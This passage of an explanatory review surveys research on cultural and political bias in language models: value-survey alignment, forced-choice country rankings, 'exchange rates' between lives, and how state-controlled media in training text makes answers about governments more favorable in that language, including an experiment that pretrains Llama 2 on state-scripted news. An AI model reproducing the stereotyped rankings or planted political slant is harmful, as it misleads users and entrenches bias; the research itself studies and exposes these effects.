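Models with better language skills sometimes match local values better, but not always. In the Gemma family, they did so in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among OpenAI's models, those with better skills matched local values less well in English and Portuguese, and skill made no clear difference in Danish or Dutch. Among OLMo models, the match improved with language skill only in Danish and Dutch.

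When answering in English and Portuguese, all nine models were closer to American values than to those of the other countries in the comparison. The same was true of only one model in Danish and none in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that text in a language spoken mainly in one country expresses a more uniform set of values, which would keep models' answers in that language from leaning toward American values. The evidence for this is narrow because it comes from only two small, rich European countries.

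The best models reached a correlation of about 0.7 with a population's views. Most of the countries in the study correlate with one another at between 0.7 and 0.95, on a slightly different measure, so one country's views would often be about as good a guide to another's as the model is.

### Retraining a model toward a population

Developers can also try to change a model's values by fine-tuning it on survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tried this after comparing three open models with respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States. Slovakia was used in place of Poland, which the seventh wave doesn't cover. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on the question about God.

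| Model and origin | China | Slovakia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

No model did best on its home population, and the Chinese model did worst on China. It kept giving fairly religious answers for Chinese personas, although 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, the least religious answer. This result comes from one question and one very small Chinese model, and other tests suggest that models do reflect their home cultures. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), for example, found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Chinese models favored harmony and Western models favored autonomy.

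For Bielik and Qwen, the researchers picked the five personas each model matched worst and trained the model on the most common answers such people gave to about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion. Bielik's five were all American, and its distance for them on the question about God fell by an average of 16.8%. But its distance for Chinese personas rose by 50.2%, because the training had pushed its answers toward religion for everyone. Afterwards, its five worst-matched personas were all older Chinese people. Qwen's five were all Chinese, and training worsened the match for four of them.

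An average over all the other personas would have hidden this, since Slovak personas improved while Chinese ones got worse.

### Answers that change with the format

The main objection to all this work is that a model may have no stable values to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

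One study first tested whether models' answers stay stable when the format of a question changes but its meaning does not. It used 180 survey questions with answers from 15 countries, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Two auditors who used different formats could therefore place the same model near different countries.

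The instability also appeared in a task that didn't mention values. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models to rate them. The apparent preferences changed with the number of points on the rating scale and with whether the models had to give reasons.

Khan and colleagues tested a second assumption, that a model close to a culture on a few issues will be close to it on others. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then checked whether fewer dimensions gave the same groups. With only one or two, the match was barely better than chance. This held for both human survey data and the models' answers, so it shows a weakness of short questionnaires more than of models.

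The third is that prompts can make a model represent a culture. When told to answer as a typical person from each of the 15 countries, models gave answers that were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With an automatically optimized prompt, the ratio was 1.94. Part of this gap may come from comparing single replies with national averages. The averages tend to be moderate, while each reply has to be one of four options, so an individual citizen's answers could also be far from the national average.

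In their last test, Khan and colleagues revisited an earlier study that had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and derived exchange rates between those lives. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of the study's 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored some countries over others. When they used a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries came out equal.

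The forced answers may still reflect a real tendency that would matter in a task where the model has to choose. But a forced choice can't show that the model would rank those lives if it were free not to.

Khan and colleagues say their work doesn't make cultural evaluation "fundamentally invalid", and several findings hold up well. All ten models on the cultural map leaned toward self-expression values, even after averaging over several wordings. But neither map study reordered the answer options, so the results are weak evidence on whether GPT-4o is closer to Finland or to the Netherlands. The April 2026 audit found individualist advice in free-form replies, which have no options to reorder, though that finding depends on the judges. Rystrøm and colleagues designed their method partly to address the objection that models' answers are unstable, by pooling many imagined opinions and allowing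 for inconsistency. Their nine models were still less consistent than human samples, but all nine leaned toward American values in English and Portuguese.

Cultural prompting holds up as an improvement on average. For any one country it is unreliable, as Finland's result had already shown.

### Is the majority the right target?

Even a perfect measurement would not settle what a model should aim for. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, around 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans. A model that always supports abortion when answering as an American matches the majority but never represents the roughly two in five Americans who oppose it.

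Common scoring methods reward a model for always giving a country's majority answer. Suppose 60% of a country chooses one answer and 40% another, and a model has to guess what individual respondents said. If it always gives the majority answer, it is right 60% of the time. If it gives the two answers in their true proportions, it represents the country more accurately but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

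In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries. Every model then matched individual respondents more closely, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models also became much more uniform. On a measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries, humans scored 37.9, the original models 17.5 to 31.2, and the fine-tuned ones below 11. People used an average of 3.6 different answers per question, and the fine-tuned models little more than one.

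Comparing whole distributions avoids rewarding models for uniform answers, but still groups people by country. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) instead compares models with groups inside a country, such as Chinese Buddhists. A model's distance from a national culture has no clear meaning if the country's people don't share one set of answers. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses a statistical method to test whether they do, and compares countries with low and high ethnic diversity.

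The right target also depends on the task. A company that uses a model to forecast a survey needs the full distribution of opinion, including minority views. A person who asks for advice may hold views far from the national average. The married woman in the audit has said that she wants to keep her career, and disapproval from most people in her country would not make giving it up better advice. Information about that disapproval would still help the model advise her, because she will have to live with it.

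Matching a population's views more closely can also have a moral downside. Eren and colleagues cite a study that found that models less aligned with Western populations were more likely to produce answers that conflict with human-rights principles. Where most people in a country would deny a right to a minority, a developer has to choose between matching the majority's views and protecting the minority, and survey data can't settle that choice.

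## How models rank countries and weigh their people

Researchers can check a model's opinions against surveys of what people in different countries believe, but no survey settles which country has smarter people or how many lives in one country are worth a life in another. To find out how models treat such questions, researchers make them choose between two options thousands or even millions of times and turn the choices into a ranking. Two studies that did this with closely related OpenAI models produced almost opposite rankings. In one, rich Western countries ranked near the top on many qualities. In the other, American lives counted for less than lives in any other country charted.

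### From forced choices to a ranking

Suppose a model has to choose which of two countries has better bread, and the countries in the test are France, Japan and Chad. That makes three pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders makes six questions. A country gains a point if the model picks it both times and loses a point if the model picks it neither time. If the answer changes with the order, neither country scores. With invented answers, the scoring looks like this:

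| Pair | Answer in first order | Answer in reverse order | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Japan | France | France | France +1, Japan −1 |
| Japan, Chad | Japan | Japan | Japan +1, Chad −1 |
| France, Chad | France | Chad | None |

France ends with 1 point, Japan with 0 and Chad with −1. France therefore ranks two places above Chad, even though the model showed no consistent preference between them and picked whichever came first. If the model had picked France over Japan, Japan over Chad and Chad over France, every country would score 0, the same result as if the model had no preferences.

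### Twenty million comparisons

In *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham applied this scoring to 20.3 million queries. They queried GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, through the API between March and May 2025, although they describe the work as an audit of ChatGPT. GPT-4o mini cost a twentieth as much as the larger GPT-4o. The researchers compared the two models on only one question, about which country is friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the answers differed about 3% of the time.

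The audit covered 197 countries and territories, American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighborhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. Some of the 311 questions come close to having a factual answer, such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector. Others are matters of taste or insults, such as which country has better vibes or smellier people. Ranking all the countries on one question took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. Each query included an instruction to pick one place and reply with only its name.

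According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, ChatGPT usually favored richer places. It tended to pick the United States, Western Europe and parts of East Asia as smarter, happier or more innovative, and was far more likely to place large parts of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America near the bottom. It ranked Chad last for "smarter". Within Brazil, it ranked richer states such as São Paulo as smarter than northern ones such as Amazonas. Asked where people are more beautiful, it favored neighborhoods with more white or affluent residents in all three cities studied.

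Wealth did not decide everything. Iran ranked first for poetry and Costa Rica for vibes, and Brazil and Nigeria did well on music.

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on insulting questions about people, such as who is uglier or more stupid, and least common on subjects like safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught the model to avoid judging individuals but did not teach it to avoid judging societies.

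They sort the biases behind the rankings into five overlapping types.

| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Training text covers some places far more than others, mostly in English | France ranks first for art and bread, and the last places go to tiny Brunei and the Marshall Islands |
| Pattern | Words that often occur together raise or lower a place, whatever the evidence | Phrases such as "smart Finns" help rich countries rank as smarter |
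| Averaging | Many different sources shrink to one dominant association | Iran ranks first for poetry, on the fame of poets such as Rumi |
| Trope | The model repeats a familiar stereotype | Costa Rica has the best vibes, probably because travel writing repeats its slogan "pura vida" |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality that is hard to measure | The United States and Israel score high on entrepreneurial spirit, probably because of their venture capital |

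All five types are plausible, but the audit didn't test them. Kerche and colleagues could not see the model's training text or its internal probabilities, did not compare the rankings with other statistics, and call their own discussion interpretive. The same type can also explain opposite results, as when a shortage of text about a country accounts for both a low rank (art in much of Africa) and a high one (Iranian poetry). Iran's first place might also reflect a trope or a defensible judgment about poetry.

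### Can this bias be corrected?

Kerche and colleagues argue that bias is built into generative AI and is "not a correctable anomaly", because centuries of unequal record-keeping shaped the text that models learn from. They propose remedies, such as paying to digitize local archives and screening answers for stereotypes, but expect these to reduce the harm at best. If they are right, the bias should appear in every model and persist despite attempts to remove it. Two studies that asked models for ratings instead of choices give some evidence on both points.

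In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues had five models rate the residents of 2,000 places from 0.0 to 9.9 on likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They reasoned that an unbiased model would rate every place the same, give random ratings or refuse. Instead, ratings tended to be lower where fewer infants survive, which is a sign of poverty. Their bias score is

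*B* = *ρ* × *MAD* × *α*²

where *ρ* is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, *MAD* is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and *α* is the share of questions the model answers. Suppose a model answers everything, its ratings lie 0.8 points from the mean on average, and the correlation is 0.6. The score is 0.48. If the ratings shrink to within 0.05 points of the mean but stay in the same order, the score falls to 0.03.

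Visible bias varies by model. Averaged over the five qualities, Gemini Pro scored 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo only 0.10. But GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were nearly identical, which hid most of the ordering. When Manvi and colleagues used the probabilities it assigned to different ratings, not just the most likely one, its correlation for intelligence rose from 0.22 to 0.59.

In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) repeated the ratings with six current decision models, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of labels instead of writing text. All six also rated poorer places lower on all five qualities. For intelligence, the size of the bias score was 0.45 to 0.84 in five of them and 0.05 in the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Luna rated almost every place about 5.0 and refused 8.8% of the intelligence questions, but the small differences between its ratings correlated with infant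 mortality.

The claim that the bias can't be corrected is too strong if it is about what users see, because someone who gets 5.0 for every country learns no ranking. It is more plausible if it is about the associations inside a model, which no developer in these two studies had fully removed and which could resurface whenever a prompt requires a choice.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied what models value by asking 23 models to choose which of two events they would prefer. The pairs were drawn from 500 possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact. A separate experiment on countries used events such as a certain number of people from Nigeria being saved from terminal illness. The researchers typically repeated each question ten times and asked it with the two options in both orders.

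From these choices they estimated a *utility* for each event, a number that is higher the more often the model picks that event over others. They assumed that the utility varies from one choice to the next around an average *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability that the model picks event *x* over event *y* is then

*P* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. If both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1, and a utility gap of 1.2 means that the model picks *x* 88% of the time.

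For each country, they fitted a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

Since ln 1 = 0, *b* is the utility of saving one person. The slope *a* sets how fast utility rises with the number saved. On a logarithmic curve, going from 1 person to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. The exchange rate is the number of people at which one country's curve reaches the same utility as another's.

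For example, two invented countries, X and Y, might both have *a* = 0.4, with *b* equal to 1.2 for X and 0 for Y. Saving one person in X then has a utility of 1.2. Saving *N* people in Y has the same utility when 0.4 ln *N* = 1.2, so ln *N* = 3 and *N* = *e*³, or about 20.

With the variances above, the model with that rate would pick one life in X over one in Y 88% of the time. If *b* for X is lowered to 0.8, the model still picks X 79% of the time, but the rate drops to *e*², about 7. If both slopes are then halved to 0.2, the rate rises to *e*⁴, about 55, although the model still picks one life in X over one in Y 79% of the time. A large rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a modest preference in a model that barely distinguishes 1 life from 20.

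When the slopes differ, the rate depends on the number of lives. If X has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, and Y has *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, then one life in X equals 4.5 in Y, but 100 lives in X equal about 1,400 in Y, or about 14 each.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values one Japanese life about as much as 10 American lives. In the blog post *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, Arctotherium (2025) reads their chart as giving Nigerian lives about 20 times the weight of American ones. Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany and Britain fall in between, in descending order. This ranking is close to the reverse of the usual one in *The silicon gaze*.

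The two results can both be true because the qualities a model associates with a place are different from whose rescue it treats as better news. A model might rank Nigerians low on intelligence and still favor saving them, perhaps because much writing about aid and health stresses need in poor countries. Neither study tested that explanation.

### Objections and replies

The prompts in *Utility Engineering* ask which state of the world is preferable, not whom to save. News that 100 people in some country were saved from an illness also implies that they had the illness, so choosing between two such reports isn't clearly a judgment about what lives are worth. The paper's first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world. People die of terminal illness everywhere, so in the author's view the news implies nothing special about any country, and "valuing lives" is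 still a fair description.

A critic reran the experiment with the published code but changed the wording to state that saving one group meant the other group would die. With the original wording, the model valued one Japanese life as much as 6.2 American lives. With the new wording, the figure was 1.7. The ratio between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to about 2. The three countries stayed in the same order, which suggests a real preference, but most of its apparent size came from the original wording.

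The published rates come from single-letter answers. The first author reported that the rates also move much closer to 1 when the model reasons before it answers.

Models also sometimes answer "A" whatever the options are. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over both orders, which makes it a 50–50 result. Averaging made the estimated utilities better at predicting choices that weren't used to estimate them, so the interpretation is reasonable, and this habit probably doesn't explain the country ratios. GPT-4o may have lacked a way to express indifference, since it chose "No preference" every time Khan and colleagues offered it.

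Mazeika and colleagues defend their results by noting that the utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and when prompts contained typing errors, used different option labels or followed long passages of software text. But these checks compare utilities over a wide range of events. A model can value a child's life above a kayak in every version of the prompt while the relative value it places on lives in two countries changes severalfold.

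### The same choice inside a task

People who ask a chatbot to choose between countries usually have a reason. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the results of both studies hold when the choice is part of a task. Five models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose between options either in reply to the question alone or for a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog. Each could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing.

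The country-ranking test covered 15 countries and six questions, and compared every pair of contexts. The models' choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context also made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the output. Chance alone would produce about 5%.

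Context also affected which regions ranked higher. All five models ranked richer "Global North" countries higher than usual when given the bare question, and "Global South" countries higher than usual when writing for a video blog. Audits that use the bare question, as *The silicon gaze* did, therefore probably overstate how much models favor Northern countries in other uses.

Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned toward the Global South overall on questions of taste, which Trhlik and colleagues present as evidence that a model's bias doesn't simply follow its developer's country. The choice of questions may also matter, because the four they used were about vibes, beauty, cool people and interesting culture, and none was about intelligence. Global South countries had already done well on some cultural questions in *The silicon gaze*.

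Trhlik and colleagues also estimated utilities for 50 events, including saving a life in each of seven world regions. The overall order hardly changed across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Among the events about human life, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged only 0.71, and in Qwen it was 0.42. For a typical pair of events, the ratio between their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The researchers call this ratio an exchange rate, but they calculate it by dividing one utility by another, not by finding the number of lives at which two curves meet, so it can't be used to correct the 20-to-1 figure.

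### Newer models

In October 2025, a post by Arctotherium repeated the country experiment on newer models. One person did the work on a small budget and did not let the models reason before answering, so the results need follow-up. Some models chose between outcomes in which people were saved from terminal illness, and others between outcomes in which people died.

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
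| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Illness | Nigerians highest, Americans and Europeans much lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Illness | Nigerians highest, but only 33% above the French |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Illness | Nearly equal |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Illness | Nearly equal, Americans highest |
| Kimi K2 | Illness | Order much like GPT-4o's, Nigerians less than twice Americans |
| GPT-5 | Deaths | Almost exactly equal |
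| GPT-5 Mini | Deaths | Chinese and Pakistanis high, Americans and Indians low |
| GPT-5 Nano | Deaths | Pakistanis almost 50 times Americans |

The post also covers Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, mostly on race, sex and immigration status. GPT-5's even result can't be compared with GPT-4o's because the measures differ. Questions about deaths also drew many unusable answers, and GPT-5 Nano assigned a positive utility to deaths in China, which is more likely noise in a small model than a stable preference. Still, if the other results are reliable, GPT-4o's extreme ratios are not typical of language models.

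Developers can probably change such preferences through training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They did not report how the training affected its country rates.

### What forced choices can and can't measure

In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), a ChatGPT spokesperson objected that research using forced choices and older models doesn't reflect how people typically use the product or how current models behave. Kerche and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices suppress nuance. But they also asked ChatGPT in an ordinary chat which country is the best in the world, without forcing a choice. It listed several criteria with example countries, all rich and mostly Western. One transcript is weak evidence,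 but it shows the same lean when the model answers freely.

Forced choices can show which way a model leans even when it would otherwise give equal ratings or politely refuse, but they are a poor measure of how strongly it leans. Kerche and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to 0.1. Suppose that at the standard setting of 1 a model picks Germany over Brazil 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. At 0.1, those odds are raised to the tenth power and become about 58 to 1, so the model picks Germany 98% of the time. Repeated queries in the audit got the same answer 97% of the time, but slight preferences would also produce that consistency at a temperature of 0.1.

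A forced ranking therefore overstates the bias people will see when they ask a model an open question. But software that uses a model to pick one city for an office, or one applicant for a job, also forces a choice, and a slight bias can then decide every close case in the same direction.

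## How the language of a question changes the answer about a government

Switching the language of a prompt does little to bring a model's answers closer to local values, but it has more effect on answers about governments. Commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that state control of the press is one cause of this difference.

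The researchers propose that a government that controls the press can influence a language model through its training text. The government shapes much of the text in its country's language, developers collect that text from the web, and a model trained on it repeats some of its slant when a user writes in that language. Nobody outside the companies can observe this in a commercial model because the companies don't publish their training text, so the researchers ran six studies, each examining part of this process. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their Good Authority article for general readers, says that none of the six could prove the claim alone.

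### From state media to a model's training

The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from Common Crawl, for state-coordinated text, meaning news scripted by China's Publicity Department and other media content curated by the state. Comparing runs of five consecutive words, they found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the share for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was much higher, from 3.28% to 23.98%, among documents that name political leaders and institutions, which are mostly where a model learns how people write about the government.

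Filtering out official news sites would not remove all of this text. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), one of the researchers describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages.

An open dataset can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic used, and either company could have removed such text. So the researchers looked for traces of it in five commercial models: GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They supplied the first half of phrases distinctive of state-coordinated media and checked whether the models produced the second half, allowing some errors, such as up to three wrong characters in an ending of ten. The models did so for 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases from general web text.

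This is good evidence that the models were trained on the phrases, but a model can complete a slogan from memory and still criticize the government that coined it. To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on state-scripted news. They chose this model because its original training data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

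After training on only 6,400 articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original version almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original answered that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 articles answered that China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy". The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all those with similar writing systems, which share some tokens with Chinese.

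This experiment shows that state-coordinated articles can cause a model's answers to change under artificial conditions. It doesn't measure how much they have changed the answers of ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers note in Good Authority that recently added documents tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. In commercial training, state-coordinated articles are scattered among a vast number of other documents, and post-training comes afterwards.

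### From training to the answers users get

If commercial models respond to state media as Llama 2 did, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked four models the same political questions in both languages, and an LLM judge picked the more favorable answer in each pair. Osmonbekov gives the results by model.

| Model | Pairs in which the Chinese-language answer was more favorable |
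|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

GPT-4o judged the GPT models' answers and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models' answers. A judge's bias toward its own family's writing matters less than usual here, because both answers in a pair come from the same model. But a judge could still misread tone or share the slant it is supposed to detect, so nine human raters also compared answers without knowing which language each came from. They found the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China in 75.3% of pairs.

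Questions written by researchers may also be more pointed than those people normally ask. The researchers repeated the audit with real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern.

These audits show that answers differ between languages but not why, since Chinese and English writing about China differ in many ways besides state control. They also don't show which answer is more accurate. "More favorable" only means more favorable than the English answer, and English-language coverage of China may be slanted too.

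### Why 37 countries, and why those

The remaining study, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026), tests whether the gap is larger where the state controls the media. It covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its main language. This criterion is essential to the test. Most Vietnamese speakers live in Vietnam, so the Vietnamese government can influence much of the text available in Vietnamese. But a model answering a question about Cuba in Spanish can draw on text from Spain, Mexico and Argentina, so even complete control of the Cuban press might leave little trace in the answer.

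The criterion excludes every country whose main language is Arabic, for example, because no single country has 70% of Arabic speakers. The results therefore provide little evidence about governments that share a language with many others.

The researchers compared answers in each country's language with answers in English, using 6,051 prompts and the same four models. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the answers in its own language favored its government. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little between the languages, and in some the local-language answers were slightly less favorable.

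Countries with little press freedom may also differ from the others in other ways that affect a model's answers. Some of their languages have very little text online, and a model that handles a language poorly may give vaguer, and so less critical, answers in it. A correlation can't rule this out. The Chinese studies provide evidence for the steps between low press freedom and a model's answers, and the wider comparison makes it less likely that the result is specific to China.

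### Is writing in a country's own language friendlier anyway?

Perhaps people write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do. Text in Chinese would then be friendlier to China even if officials had scripted none of it, and models would reproduce the difference.

In the training experiment, the researchers also trained Llama 2 on other Chinese text, including news that the state had not scripted. Princeton SPIA reports that state-scripted news led to more pro-government answers than this other text did, so the content of the scripted articles has an effect apart from the language. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from scripted news and how much from ordinary Chinese writing. It may also understate the effect of media control as a whole, because editors of unscripted news in China still know what they can't print.

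The results from freer countries also count against national pride as a sufficient explanation, because pride should produce a gap there too, and it mostly doesn't. The gap could still arise because people in less free countries write more favorably about their governments. Where they do so out of fear, that is an effect of state control, but some of them may be sincere.

The audited models were also more favorable toward Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. Pride in one's own country can't explain this difference, but state media's gentle treatment of friendly governments could. Ordinary Chinese people may also view Russia more warmly than people in English-speaking countries do.

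*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) keeps the language almost constant by comparing answers in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, with answers in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. In one example, ChatGPT responds to "Tell me about the Uyghur people" in Simplified Chinese by describing their language, religion and traditional way of life. The study presents the difference between this answer and the Traditional Chinese one as censorship bias. A general friendliness toward China in Chinese text can't explain differences between the scripts. But people in Taiwan have their own reasons to write less warmly about Beijing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of state control either.

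On balance, there is good evidence that state media affects models' answers, but the size of the effect is poorly established. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that any government has set out to influence language models, though their findings give governments a reason to try.

### Do current models still do it?

The models in the *Nature* audits date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since retired most of them. The researchers therefore reran the audits on models current in spring 2026 and published the results on a companion website.

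*Model Audit* covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 828 prompts about six countries in English and Chinese, and a panel of six LLM judges compared the answers. All nine were more favorable about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* repeats an earlier 37-country comparison with about 135 prompts per country and again finds that answers are more favorable in the local language where the press is less free.

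The original audits sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and the refusals usually lost. A model that refused in English and answered in Chinese would therefore have seemed to favor China in Chinese. The replication instead drops any prompt that a model refused in either language. This removes the distortion but also a lot of data. In the Chinese–English audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. The questions a model refuses may also be the ones on which it is most biased.

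DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a model can have a small gap between languages without being neutral. The judges found its Chinese answers about China more favorable than its English ones only 59% of the time, because the English answers were already strongly favorable. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", a phrase from official Chinese rhetoric.

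To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* treats each model in each language as a separate competitor, which makes 18 competitors for nine models. A judge picks the more favorable of two answers, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a strength *s* for each competitor. The probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is

*P* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

On questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages, with about 40 times the strength of the average competitor. By the formula, its answer would be more favorable than an average competitor's in about 98% of comparisons. Each model was compared directly with only two others, so many of the comparisons behind this ranking are indirect.

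The researchers also repeated the test of memorized phrases. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates in newer and larger models, but part of the increase may come from the method. The new scoring accepts a match anywhere in the output, and the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, which gave them more chances to match. This doesn't affect the comparison within each model, where the rate was still higher for state-coordinated phrases than for general web text.

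The replication shows that the pattern also appears in later models. But because the same team used much the same design, it doesn't resolve the objections to that design.

### Separating the model from the language

The replication suggests that the developer matters as well as the language. This seems to conflict with Bladon and Bent, who traced national bias to post-training rather than to the text from which a model first learns. But they mainly measured how much a model favors China in English, while Waight and colleagues mainly measured how much its answers change between languages.

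Bladon and Bent's results fit the media-control explanation fairly well. All seven of their base models leaned further toward China in Chinese than in English, although the shifts were mostly small and one model hardly ever gave a usable answer. Post-training did not clearly enlarge the language effect on average, so part of the effect may come from pretraining text, even if post-training largely determines which countries a model favors overall. However, they had Claude translate the test's invented incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, so the prompts may have triggered associations with state news as well as with the Chinese language.

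In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) tried to separate the influence of the model from that of the question's language. They tested GPT-4 and four small models, each associated with one country (Bllossom with South Korea, Qwen1.5 with China, Rakuten with Japan and Llama 3 with the United States). Each model answered in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. Kim and Kim call it *model bias* when, for example, a Chinese model gives the Chinese answer in every language, and *inference bias* when the answer follows the language of the question.

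They first asked 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its international dialing code. Answers mostly followed the language of the question. When Qwen1.5 was asked in English, human evaluators matched 56% of its answers to the United States and only 9% to China. GPT-4 often replied that, as an AI, it has no country. The scoring was not very reliable. When Bllossom was asked in Korean, an LLM judge matched 43% of its answers to Korea, while human evaluators matched 87%.

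Then they asked about four disputes: two over the ownership of groups of islands, one over the legacy of the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, and one over the Korean women whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. They asked four types of question about each dispute, from open-ended to forced choice. The table shows how often two of the models sided with their home country in disputes that involved it.

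| Language of the question | Bllossom sided with Korea | Qwen1.5 sided with China |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 7 of 12 | 6 of 8 |
| Chinese | 8 of 12 | 5 of 8 |
| Japanese | 7 of 12 | 3 of 8 |
| English | 9 of 12 | 0 of 8 |

Bllossom's support for Korea varied little with the language of the question and was, if anything, strongest in English. Qwen1.5 favored China most often in Korean, but also in most of its Chinese answers and in none of its English ones. The language seems to have affected its answers, but they did not simply match the views of that language's speakers. With one answer per question and four disputes, these counts can illustrate the two kinds of bias but are too few to compare their size.

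A much larger study supports the idea that both the prompt's language and the model's country of origin matter. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) used 36,000 prompts that asked American and Chinese models to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language had the larger effect. On American governance and foreign policy, the model's country of origin was the better predictor.

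### When sources in different languages disagree

The language of the documents a model reads while answering can also affect its answer. Östling and Kurfalı (April 2026) tested this in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* with 12 models, including GPT-5.2, in Chinese, English, German, Russian and Turkish.

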